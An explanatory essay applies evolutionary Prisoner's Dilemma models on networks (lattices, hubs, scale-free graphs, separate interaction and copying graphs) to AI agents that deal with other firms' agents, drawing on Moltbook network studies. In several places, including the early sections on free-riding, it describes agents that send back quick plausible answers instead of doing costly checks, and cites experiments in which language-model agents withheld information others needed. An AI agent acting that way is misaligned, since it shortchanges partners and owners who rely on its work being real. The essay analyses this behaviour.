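# Network structure and cooperation among deployed AI agents in the evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma

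## The question, the game and the network

The evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma is a model of how cooperation spreads or dies out in a population. Pairs of players play a game in which cheating scores higher than helping, and players with higher scores attract more imitators. Researchers first used such models to study animal behaviour and later human behaviour. Cooperation disappears if everyone can meet everyone, but it sometimes survives if each player meets only a fixed set of neighbours. Many researchers try to work out which networks allow it to survive.

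Companies now have a practical reason to care, because they let their AI agents (programs that plan and act on an owner's behalf) work with other companies' agents. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard for this, originally developed by Google. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), more than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, with production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant's agent that places an urgent ingredient order with suppliers' agents. The restaurant's agent hands over a task and gets back a result, but cannot see how the supplier's agent did the work. Operators can let agents find one another through a catalogue or enter the addresses of partner agents directly.

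Suppose forty firms in a supply chain each deploy an agent and directly enter the addresses of the partner agents it can contact. A wholesaler's agent asks a carrier's agent to confirm a delivery slot, and the carrier's agent asks the wholesaler's to check what is in a shipment. The deployment graph is the map of which agents can interact. On each link, an agent can either check properly, which uses computing time its owner pays for, or send back a quick, plausible answer and leave its partner to bear the damage. Occasionally a firm notices that a partner's agent earns more than its own and copies that agent's settings. Will careful checking last in this network?

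Agents can free-ride without anyone intending it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that greedy behaviour can arise when agents each use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve their own scores. In the experiments of *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), language-model agents withheld or delayed information that other agents needed, although they lost nothing by sending it. The game below is harsher, because an agent that helps lowers its own score.

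### The game

In a Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. Four payoffs define it: R (reward) for each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) for each when both defect, T (temptation) for a defector who meets a cooperator, and S (the "sucker's payoff") for that cooperator. The order must be T > R > P > S, as Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, state it. The usual textbook numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The entries show what "you" earn:

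| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player earns more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Much of the theory uses a simpler version, the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays and gives nothing. If a careful check costs the agent's owner 1 and saves the partner 3, the matrix is:

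| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| You defect | b = 3 | 0 |

Here a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains exactly c, whether the partner cooperates or defects. Not every Prisoner's Dilemma has this property; in the first matrix, the gain was 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

Many simulations use the weak Prisoner's Dilemma instead. Mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting on a cooperator pays T, somewhere between 1 and 2, and everything else pays 0. With T = 1.5:

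| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| You defect | 1.5 | 0 |

The game is "weak" because a player who faces a defector loses nothing by cooperating, which puts it on the border of the true Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers like it because it has only one free parameter. Many papers call that parameter b, which is easy to confuse with the benefit b of the donation game. Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that on a lattice the weak game behaves much like a true dilemma in which exploited cooperators lose only a little. Results from the weak game are a poor guide when exploited cooperators lose a lot.

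### Why defection takes over a mixed population

A population is well-mixed when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a large well-mixed population playing the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, let x be the share of cooperators. A random partner cooperates with probability x, so a defector expects 3x per game and a cooperator expects 3x − 1. The defector therefore expects c more than the cooperator, whatever the value of x. For example, their expected payoffs are 2.7 and 1.7 when nine in ten cooperate, and 0.3 and −0.7 when one in ten do.

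Now let strategies that earn more spread. The standard description is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. For two strategies it becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff) = −c·x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so x falls towards zero from any mixed start. Starting from 90%, the share of cooperators drops to about 55% after two units of time and 6% after five. Defectors earn more than cooperators at every moment, but both types earn less as cooperation declines, and average earnings fall from 1.8 per game to about 0.1.

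The same result holds for any Prisoner's Dilemma, because the payoff gap is x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P) and both brackets are negative. In the weak game the second bracket is zero, but the first is still negative. Szabó and Fáth get the same end state with a noisier rule, under which players sometimes copy someone who earns less, regardless of how many random partners each player has. So giving agents more contacts does not increase cooperation as long as the contacts are random.

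The calculation depends on one thing that a network can change: cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often.

### Graphs, hubs and communities

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them. Here the nodes are agents. In most models, linked agents play the game with each other and can also copy each other's strategies. If the agents someone plays with differ from the agents they can copy, the model needs two graphs. The interaction graph shows who plays with whom, and the replacement graph shows who can copy whose strategy.

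An agent's degree, written k, is the number of its links. In a regular graph, all agents have the same degree. A well-mixed population corresponds to the complete graph, in which every agent is linked to every other. A hub is an agent whose degree is far above the average, and degree heterogeneity is how unevenly links are spread across agents. A network can have a hub even when its average degree is low. In a star of 100 agents, where one central agent is linked to each of the others and there are no other links, the average degree is 1.98 and the centre's degree is 99.

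In a scale-free network the degrees follow a power law: the share of nodes with degree k falls off as k raised to a fixed negative power, slowly enough that very large hubs occur. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, gave the standard recipe for growing one:

1. Start with a few nodes.
2. At each step add one new node with m links, which go to m different existing nodes.
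3. Choose those nodes at random, but with probability proportional to the degree each already has. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to get the new link as a node with one.

Each step adds m links, and each link has two ends, so the average degree settles at 2m. The share of nodes with degree k approaches 2m²/k³. For m = 2 the average degree is 4, but about one node in a hundred has 20 or more links, and these nodes account for about a tenth of all link ends. The earliest nodes become the hubs, because the degree of a node that joined at step s grows in proportion to √(t/s), where t is the current step. A node that joined at step 100 has on average ten times its original number of links by step 10,000.

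Barabási and Albert also checked that their model needs both growth and a preference for well-connected nodes. Large hubs practically vanish without the preference, and without growth the network fills up until every node is linked to every other. A supply chain in which each newcomer connects to the largest platforms might grow in roughly this way, but operators choose partners for many reasons, so only counting the actual links can show whether the network is scale-free. This matters because Santos and Pacheco showed in 2005 that scale-free networks can greatly promote cooperation, a result that the textbook chapter *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* takes as its starting point.

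A community is a group of agents with many links inside the group and few to the rest. If twenty of the forty firms are food suppliers that deal constantly with one another, the other twenty are carriers that do the same, and three links join the two sets, the deployment graph has two communities. A graph can have communities without having a hub.

### How clusters survive on a lattice

The clearest demonstration that network structure affects cooperation uses a network with neither hubs nor communities. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square lattice, like the squares of a large chessboard, and had each play the weak game with its eight surrounding neighbours. Each player adds up its earnings, then adopts the strategy of whoever earned most among its neighbours and itself. All players update at the same time. They do not remember earlier rounds and cannot punish or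 reward each other.

A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing while its neighbours earn T each, so it switches at once. Cooperators do better in a block. Along a long straight front between cooperators and defectors, a front-row cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while a defector facing it has three and earns 3T. Behind the front, cooperators earn 8 and defectors earn 0. The front-row defector compares 5 with 3T and turns cooperator if T is below 5/3. The front-row cooperator sees the defectors' 3T but also the 8 earned by the cooperators behind it, so it would defect only if T were above 8/3. With T = 1.5, the front-row defectors earn 4.5 and see cooperators earning 5, so the cooperators advance one row per round.

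Defectors earn the most from each cooperating neighbour, but they end up with few such neighbours because those around them copy their success. For example, a single defector inside a cooperating region earns 8T, more than anyone nearby, so all eight neighbours copy it. In the resulting three-by-three block, the central defector earns nothing and the corner defectors earn 5T each. Szabó and Fáth work out that for T between 1 and 7/5 the block then shrinks back to one cell, and the cycle repeats without defection spreading further.

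Corners and ragged edges favour defectors more than straight fronts do, and in a narrow band of T, cooperators and defectors each keep gaining ground in some places. The textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* reproduces an example from the 1992 paper. Its players also play against themselves, which helps cooperators, so a straight front of cooperators can advance up to T = 2 instead of 5/3. With T = 1.85, clusters of both types expand, collide and break up indefinitely, while the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 for most starting conditions. In a well-mixed population playing the same game, that share would fall to zero.

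The mechanism is sound, but the exact limits depend on an artificial rule that all players update at the same time. When Szabó and Fáth let players update one at a time, at random moments and with occasional errors, the fronts became irregular and cooperation survived only up to a lower value of T. Firms that copy one another's agent settings are unlikely to do so simultaneously, so the original model's higher limits on T are a poor basis for planning.

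### What counts as "sustained"

Researchers use at least three yardsticks for the survival of cooperation, and a network can pass one and fail another.

Simulation studies usually report the final share of cooperators, averaged over the last rounds of a long run and over many runs. The 0.318 above is such an average. It is easy to read, but it can depend on the starting mix of cooperators and defectors. On the lattice, it depends on that mix for most values of T, since a random start with few cooperators contains few compact clusters of them.

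Mathematicians more often study fixation. In their models, a population of N agents starts with one cooperator and the rest defectors, and agents copy one another's strategies, with no new ones coming in. Because the population is finite, one strategy eventually takes over completely. If payoffs had no influence, each agent's strategy would have the same chance of taking over, 1/N. Selection is said to favour cooperation when the lone cooperator's chance is higher than that. The rule that b/c must exceed the degree k, which Nowak and colleagues give for regular graphs, comes from this theory. Among 100 agents, a fixation probability of 1.2% is enough to meet the criterion, even though the cooperator's strategy still dies out in almost 99 cases of 100. The forty firms want to know how much of the work gets done properly, and meeting this criterion alone gives them little assurance about that.

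Experiments measure the rate of cooperative choices, which typically falls in the early rounds and then levels off. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put language models in the network positions that people had held in an earlier experiment. The payoffs were 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 otherwise, which is the weak game with T at about 1.43. Over the whole run, people cooperated in 36.8% of their choices on a lattice and 40.5% on a network with unequal degrees. Of the nine language models, the one closest to the human data cooperated in 29.1% and 31.4%, respectively.

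This measure is the closest to what an operator would see in the logs, but a steady rate of cooperation can't be attributed to the network without comparing it with the rate among the same agents in a mixed population. When the experimenters reshuffled people's links every round, about four-fifths of the cooperation remained. In theory, too, Szabó and Fáth show that even a well-mixed population keeps some cooperators, though never more than half, if players choose their own best reply with random errors instead of copying others.

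An analyst judging a real deployment first maps who plays with whom and who copies whom, then examines the hubs, the payoffs and how agents change strategy. The analyst uses these to work out the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires on the graph. Communities, and any freedom to change links, can alter the result. Experiments with people, followed by tests of the agents themselves on the graph, show how far to trust the result.

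## Map who interacts with whom and who copies whom

Operators can usually map their agents' contacts from their own settings and logs. Copying is harder to trace, because nobody sets it up on purpose.

### Drawing the deployment graph

An analyst can work in four steps:

1. List the agents. Each separately configured agent gets a node, with its owner, its model and its instructions noted beside it.
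2. Add every link that the settings allow. Partner addresses, access lists and catalogue entries show which agents can reach one another.
3. Go through the logs for a fixed period and mark which links the agents used, how often, and which side started each exchange.
4. For the interaction graph, keep only the links on which both agents choose between costly help and a cheap imitation of it.

Steps 2 and 3 can produce very different graphs. If the forty firms' agents find one another through a catalogue, all 780 possible pairs are allowed and the deployment graph is complete. If the logs show that each agent deals with four regular partners, only 80 of those pairs actually play the game.

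Step 4 can remove whole parts of the map. When one firm owns both agents on a link, it bears the c of the careful check and also receives b, so it has a strong reason to make them cooperate. A dilemma remains on that link only if the firm trains or rewards each agent on its own score.

### Common shapes

In the simplest network, an orchestrator splits up a job, hands the parts to workers and assembles the results. The workers have no contact with one another, so the graph is a star. The average degree of a star is a poor guide to the required benefit-to-cost ratio, so the analyst has to compute that ratio from the whole graph.

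In a pipeline, each agent passes its work to the next. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes several published designs. MetaGPT imitates a software company's workflow by writing standard operating procedures into the agents' prompts. MacNet arranges agents in a directed acyclic graph, so work can branch and merge but never returns to an agent that has already handled it. Mixture-of-Agents stacks agents in layers and combines their intermediate answers. In a strict pipeline, a careless early agent harms later agents, which cannot harm it in return. The donation game requires that each agent be able to help the other, so step 4 removes these links unless later agents also do something costly for earlier ones.

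A mesh of peers has links running in many directions and no permanent centre. The forty firms form a mesh if they enter one another's addresses in A2A. A full mesh is a complete graph, which does not protect cooperation. A sparse mesh is closest to the regular graphs used in the theory.

On an open platform, agents meet through a public feed or directory, and nobody decides the links in advance. Only the logs record the graph, which changes as accounts join and leave.

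Personal agents don't fit neatly into any of these yet. Meta's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, and Constantin (2026) reports that it books, buys and negotiates on the user's behalf. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it also works across the apps a person uses daily. These sources don't show how often Muse deals with another agent. If large shops use agents of their own, each shop's agent becomes a hub linked to thousands of Muse agents that have no links to one another.

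Meta and OpenAI have both shown interest in direct contact between agents. DW reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent software OpenClaw, to work on personal agents that will interact with each other. Meta bought Moltbook, a forum for agents, the same month. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah, who described the attraction as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry would determine which agents can contact each other, but it wouldn't show which ones actually do.

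### Moltbook, a measured case

On Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, agents post, comment on posts and reply to comments in topic groups called submolts. For *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) downloaded the posts available on 2 February and drew a directed link from each commenting agent to the agent it answered. Their graph has 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links, so the average agent answered about nine others.

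The top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and few links ran both ways. Highly connected agents, or hubs, dealt mostly with poorly connected ones. This is a warning sign, because the benefit of hubs for cooperation depends partly on links between them.

Hou and Ji also looked for communities using modularity, which measures how many more links fall inside groups than chance would produce. They compared the real network with versions in which they shuffled the links at random but kept each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links the same. The real network had clearly higher modularity than the shuffled ones, and its communities were fairly equal in size.

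Moltbook has hubs and communities, the two features that can sustain cooperation. But few of its links are mutual, which undermines both, since a game needs two players who respond to each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that only 19.7% of directed links were returned in the platform's first three and a half days, against 30–70% in some human social networks. Counted by pairs, about 6,900 of the 63,246 pairs of agents in contact, or 11%, had replied to each other.

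The measured network depends heavily on what counts as a link. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that only about 1% of links were returned over the first twelve days. However, they could collect only comments made directly on posts, and at most 100 per post, so replies within threads are missing. An analyst who maps a deployment from partial logs can miss interactions in the same way without noticing.

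In the theory, a hub plays with all its neighbours and can be copied by them. Accounts with many links don't always fit that description. In Holtz's data, the median agent had received replies from six others but had replied to just one, while a few accounts replied to enormous numbers. Price and colleagues found that the accounts that commented most widely were mostly different from those that drew the comments. An account that comments widely but gets no replies has many links in the network, but it isn't a hub in the theory's sense.

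#### Do the hubs last?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, drew a separate graph for each day and ranked the agents by PageRank, which scores agents highly if they get attention from other high-scoring agents. They looked for "supernodes", the agents above the largest gap in the scores. No day had more than nine, and their identities changed from day to day. The share of influence held by the top few agents fell sharply after the first days.

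This is compatible with Hou and Ji, because degrees can be very unequal every day even if different agents are at the top each time, and looking for the largest gap picks out only a few extreme accounts, not everyone with many links. But it weakens any argument that relies on hubs. A cooperating hub helps cooperation by earning well and being copied over many rounds, and it can't do that if it is an ordinary node by the next day. Price and colleagues found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last recorded action, so many accounts had hardly any history. Analysts should choose a period of logs about as long as strategies take to spread, because adding up months of logs can produce a hub that never existed at any one time.

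#### Who was behind the agents?

Another objection is that people were steering the agents. OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook agents, wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used this rhythm to look for human intervention. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person had probably prompted them, and the rest were unclear. The split is rough because irregular posting can have other causes, such as an unreliable server. The irregular accounts were the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown, which gives the method some support.

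A few operators can create many of the links in a graph like Hou and Ji's. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data, until the platform intervened and their share of activity fell to 0.5%. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found roughly 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. Hou and Ji themselves call Moltbook a hybrid of people and AI.

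Human steering is a smaller problem for studying cooperation than it sounds, because the theory allows people to choose an agent's strategy as long as the analyst knows where new strategies come from. If people choose them, the copying links run between people. A bigger limitation is that commenting on a forum is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Moltbook is evidence about the shapes that agent networks can take, but those shapes don't show how much the agents cooperate.

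The platform has grown much larger since those first measurements. The Decoder reported at the time of the sale that existing customers could keep using it temporarily, but agents were still posting in mid-June 2026. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents up to 15 June, about ten times as many agents as in Hou and Ji's graph. In the October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia and colleagues (2026) count about 185,000 active agents and still find very unequal activity. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) again found hubs in a small later sample of 3,050 posts, with an average degree of 4.2 and only weakly separated communities. The detailed figures for mutual links and for links between hubs all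 come from the first two weeks and may not describe the platform under Meta.

### Drawing the replacement graph

To draw the replacement graph, the analyst traces each agent's most recent change in behaviour to its source. The source is sometimes a partner, but it may just as well be the vendor, who updated one model at thousands of nodes, or a popular prompt that the operator copied from the internet.

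Much of an agent's behaviour on Moltbook comes from files written by its owner. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files, such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner can copy a file from anyone, even if their agents have never interacted. The platform also supplies a file, SKILL.md, which includes suggestions for what to post. Li found that content following those suggestions got 4.9 times as much engagement as other content.

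There is also direct evidence that agents on Moltbook don't pick up much from those they interact with. Li and colleagues compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Imitation should have made the later posts closer in meaning to the one the agent commented on. On average they were no closer, and the results were much the same when the researchers substituted a random post from the same day. Agents also didn't shift towards the kinds of post that had earned them the most upvotes. The study tested topics and wording rather than cooperation, but its results don't support the usual assumption that strategies spread through interaction links.

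Business agents have further reasons not to copy their partners. A2A hides how a partner's agent works, so a firm that sees a partner doing well still has to get the settings some other way. Partners also tend to have different jobs. *Bribery games on inter-dependent regular networks* models players in two social roles who play against the other role but copy strategies only from their own. Orchestrators and workers fit that pattern, and the forty firms might too. If a carrier's agent mostly checks shipments for wholesalers, its owner is more likely to copy another carrier than a wholesaler. In the extreme case, no link is used for both playing and copying.

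### What separate graphs cost

Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, worked out what happens when the two graphs differ. Each agent plays the donation game with h partners and can copy any of g role models. Of its partners, l are also role models, so l is the overlap. At each step a random agent gives up its strategy and takes one from its role models, chosen in proportion to their success, a rule called death-birth updating. Selection favours cooperation if

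b/c > hg/l.

When the two graphs are identical, h, g and l all equal k, and the condition becomes the familiar b/c > k.

The formula is easier to understand as b × l/(hg) > c. Suppose a cooperator's strategy spreads along a random copying link, and the new cooperator then helps a random partner. The chance that this help goes back to the original cooperator is l/(hg). The benefit multiplied by that chance must exceed the cost. If agents never copy their partners, l is zero, help never returns in this way, and no benefit-to-cost ratio can satisfy the condition.

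Here is the result for agents with four partners each:

| Whom an agent can copy | h | g | l | Chance that help returns | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its four partners | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Its four partners and sixteen other agents | 4 | 20 | 4 | 1/20 | 20 |
| Two of its partners and two other agents | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1/8 | 8 |

In the second row, every partner is still a role model, and no agent has gained or lost a partner. The requirement rises fivefold only because operators consider more agents to copy. A public leaderboard of agent settings could have this effect. With b = 3 and c = 1, as in the example of the careful check, even the first row's requirement is not met.

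This follows from how clusters form. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that an agent and one of its role models share a recent source for their strategy with probability 1/(g − 1), which is 1/3 with four role models and 1/19 with twenty. Otherwise, their strategies match only as often as those of two random agents. A partner that is not a role model is effectively a random member of the population, so the population behaves more like a well-mixed one as the overlap between partners and role models shrinks relative to h or g.

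The result assumes that both graphs are regular, that there are far more agents than links per agent, and that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs change an agent's chance of being copied only slightly. It also depends on the copying rule. If an agent can keep its own strategy when it has done well, the condition becomes b/c > h(g + 2)/l, which gives thresholds of 6, 22 and 12 for the three rows.

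Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, tested the death-birth formula on random regular graphs, with 15 million simulation runs for each combination of settings. The results matched the formula very closely, apart from a correction for small populations. With 100 agents, cooperation needed a c/b about 0.018 lower than the formula gives. This correction barely changes the first row of the table, but it raises the required b/c in the second from 20 to about 31. The formula doesn't apply to forty firms that each watch twenty others, which will probably behave much like a mixed population.

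The rule that more overlap helps cooperation is less certain on graphs with hubs. Ohtsuki and colleagues mention that the underlying approximation deviates from simulations on scale-free networks. In *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, Peña and Rochat (2012) simulated a dilemma played in groups instead of pairs. They compared agents who could copy everyone they played with against agents who could copy only some of them. The wider choice of role models helped cooperation slightly on a ring but reduced it on Barabási–Albert networks, which have hubs. More overlap is therefore a good rule for pairwise games on regular graphs, but on a graph with hubs the analyst has to simulate the actual interaction and copying graphs.

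### When many agents run the same model

All of these models give each node its own strategy, which changes independently of the others. This describes forty agents poorly if twenty-five of them run one vendor's model with the default prompt, because an update changes all twenty-five at once. A replacement graph of forty nodes has no natural way to represent that change, since no agent has copied a neighbour. The analyst can add the vendor as an extra node with one-way links to its twenty-five agents, but then the formula above no longer applies, because it assumes mutual links and equal degrees.

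The 1/N test for whether selection favours cooperation changes too, because it assumes that cooperation starts with a single agent. If an update turns five of the forty agents into cooperators together, then on a regular graph they would take over by chance with probability 5/40, or 12.5%. A takeover probability of 10% would then mean that selection works against cooperation, even though it is well above 1/40, or 2.5%.

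Clusters also lose some of their protection. On the lattice, cooperators inside a cluster are safe as long as those at its edge keep cooperating, but an update can suddenly switch the inside to defection. An update can also create a large group of cooperators in one step, which copying between neighbours might never produce.

Shared models can favour cooperation if the vendor tunes the model to raise the average score of all its agents. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and each agent has four partners, two of which run the same model as it does. If the vendor makes the model careless, each agent saves 4 by not checking but loses 6 because its two same-model partners stop checking for it, so the careful model scores higher. With only one same-model partner, the loss is 3 and the careless model scores higher. More generally, cooperation raises the average score when the share of partners running the same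 model exceeds c/b, assuming that the other agents don't react. This is Hamilton's rule from biology, with the share in place of relatedness. It applies only if the vendor makes the choice and aims to raise the average. An owner who changes the settings of a single agent still gains by defecting.

Agents running the same model can behave differently because their prompts, memory and tasks differ. Lai and colleagues followed 30,076 active agents on Moltbook and found that their output became slightly more alike over the weeks, while a minority stayed distinctive. The owners of the distinctive agents tended to give them material from their own interests and experience. Using models from different vendors doesn't guarantee independence, though. Lai and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that the outputs of different language models resemble one another far more than people's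 answers do.

These studies measured text, and two agents with different styles may be equally careless about checking a shipment. The analyst therefore has to count independent strategies by what the agents do when helping a partner means giving something up. If forty agents react to the same requests in only three ways, the analyst has three strategies spread over forty positions and needs to find out who can change each strategy.

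## What hubs do to cooperation

In many simulations, networks with hubs keep far more cooperation than networks without them, even though a careless agent at a hub can do a lot of damage. A wholesaler's agent with twenty suppliers, for example, takes part in twenty exchanges per round, and if agents copy successful partners, it has twenty possible imitators.

### The 2005 simulations

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco placed 10,000 agents on Barabási–Albert networks with an average of four links per agent. The agents played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, and a random half of them started as cooperators. In each round, every agent played once with each neighbour and added up its earnings. It then picked one neighbour at random. If that neighbour had earned more, the agent copied its strategy with probability

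p = (neighbour's earnings − own earnings) / (T × k),

where k is here the larger of the two agents' degrees. The divisor keeps p between 0 and 1. All agents updated at the same time and never copied a neighbour that had earned less. Santos and Pacheco let each run settle for 10,000 rounds, averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000, and repeated this 100 times for each value of T.

Cooperators survived on regular graphs only when T was close to 1, but they dominated on Barabási–Albert networks over the whole range from 1 to 2.

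In later simulations with the same copying rule, Li, Wu and colleagues (2009) found that everyone on a Barabási–Albert network cooperated up to T = 1.4 (*Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*). At T = 2, about 40% still cooperated when agents had eight links on average, which is a lot for such a strong temptation. The advantage of scale-free networks shrinks as agents get more links.

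Hubs can promote cooperation even when the number of links per agent doesn't follow an exact power law. In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues simulated networks ranging from Barabási–Albert networks to random graphs, in which most agents have close to the average number of links. The share of cooperators fell smoothly as links became more evenly distributed. Among networks with the same average number of links, larger ones had more cooperation because their biggest hubs were bigger.

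Hubs matter here because agents add up their earnings from all their links. If T is 1.5 and half of each agent's neighbours cooperate, a cooperator with four links earns 2 and a defector with four links earns 3. A cooperator with twenty links earns 10. Dividing earnings by the number of links would remove most of this advantage.

### Two hubs, step by step

A defecting hub earns even more than a cooperating one, at least at first. Suppose a cooperating hub and a defecting hub are linked to each other. Each also has 20 leaves, agents with no other links, and half of each hub's leaves cooperate. With T = 1.5, the hubs earn:

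| | Cooperating hub | Defecting hub |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 × 1 = 10 | 11 × 1.5 = 16.5 |
| After the leaves have copied their hubs | 20 × 1 = 20 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |

At the start, the defecting hub exploits its ten leaves and the other hub, which cooperates. Both hubs earn more than their leaves, so the leaves copy them. The cooperating hub gains ten more cooperating partners, but the defecting hub can no longer exploit its own leaves because they now defect. It earns only 1.5, all from the cooperating hub, which now earns 20. The defecting hub then copies the cooperating hub.

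The cooperating hub risks switching to defection mainly in the first round. It picks the defecting hub with probability 1/21 and then copies it with probability 6.5/31.5, so the risk is about 1%. By the second round, the cooperating hub already has the higher average payoff, about 12.7 compared with 8.6 for the defecting hub.

Converting the defecting hub takes longer. Once all its leaves defect, it has a 1/21 chance of picking the other hub in each round, and then copies it with probability 18.5/31.5. From then on, conversion takes about 36 rounds on average, which is another reason hubs need to last.

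Even then, the newly converted hub's leaves don't start cooperating immediately. The hub earns only 1, from the other hub, while each defecting leaf earns 1.5 by exploiting it. With one more cooperating neighbour, the hub would earn 2 and its leaves would start to copy it. In a real network, that neighbour could be a third hub or a leaf that had not yet defected.

Li and colleagues simulated two linked stars of about 50 agents each, also with T = 1.5, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Cooperation around the defecting hub fell almost to zero. The cooperating hub then converted the defecting hub, whose leaves followed. In their simulation, leaves sometimes copied one another at random, which could supply the extra cooperating neighbour.

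Poncela and colleagues found that on Barabási–Albert networks, the agents that never stopped cooperating once a run had settled formed a single connected group, which always contained the most connected agents. When the temptation payoff T was above 1.7, almost all agents above a certain degree belonged to this group, and almost none below it did. Agents inside the group were shielded from defectors and gave agents at its edge a reliable payoff. Permanent defectors were scattered in separate groups and gained nothing from being next to one another.

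### Harsher games and smaller populations

In 2006 Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, went beyond the weak game by varying S as well as T, with R fixed at 1 and P at 0. This gave them the full Prisoner's Dilemma and two milder games. In the Snowdrift game, S is positive, so cooperating is the better reply to a defector. In the Stag Hunt, T is below 1, so cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator. They used 10,000 agents and compared four kinds of network:

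| Network | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | Cooperators and defectors coexist | Cooperation dies out if being exploited costs too much | Cooperation dies out |
| Random graph with mildly unequal degrees | Defectors gain the upper hand only at higher temptations | Cooperation survives higher costs | Cooperation survives in the easier cases |
| Scale-free network with randomly shuffled links | Cooperators dominate at every temptation | Cooperators survive at still higher costs, partly alongside defectors | Both types coexist over a wider range |
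| Barabási–Albert network | Defectors disappear | Cooperators eliminate defectors where the two coexisted on the shuffled network | Cooperation survives larger losses from exploitation |

Hubs largely offset the temptation to defect, but a negative S still seriously threatened cooperation. The careful check with b = 3 and c = 1 has a negative S. When its payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1, T is 1.5 and S is −0.5.

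When S is negative, a cooperating hub loses payoff on every link to a defector, so having many links can lower its total payoff. In the two-hub example with b = 3 and c = 1, a newly converted hub does 21 careful checks and receives one, so it earns 3 − 21 = −18. Each of its defecting leaves earns 3, so the hub will soon copy one of them and defect again. It needs nine cooperating neighbours to earn more than its defecting leaves, compared with two in the weak game.

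Santos and colleagues report the same results for populations from 100,000 down to about 100, although chance makes them less clear in the smallest ones. Forty firms are an even smaller population, so an analyst shouldn't expect the network to determine a single outcome.

### Two possible endings

Individual runs can differ widely from their average. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) asked whether cooperators tend to become more or less common at each possible share of the population. They used 1,000 agents with an average of four links and a game equivalent to the donation game.

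On networks where all agents had the same degree, the population moved towards a mixture of cooperators and defectors. On Barabási–Albert networks, cooperators spread until almost all agents cooperated if their share of the population exceeded a threshold; otherwise, they could not take over enough hubs and declined. The threshold was higher when the temptation to defect was stronger, and it changed during a run as cooperators gathered around hubs.

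Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs with the same payoffs, equivalent to b/c = 5, both starting with half the agents cooperating. One ended in full cooperation and the other in full defection. If half of all runs end in full cooperation and half in full defection, the average share of cooperators is 50%, even though no run ends near 50%. The forty firms get only one run, so they need to know how often runs end in full cooperation, as well as the average.

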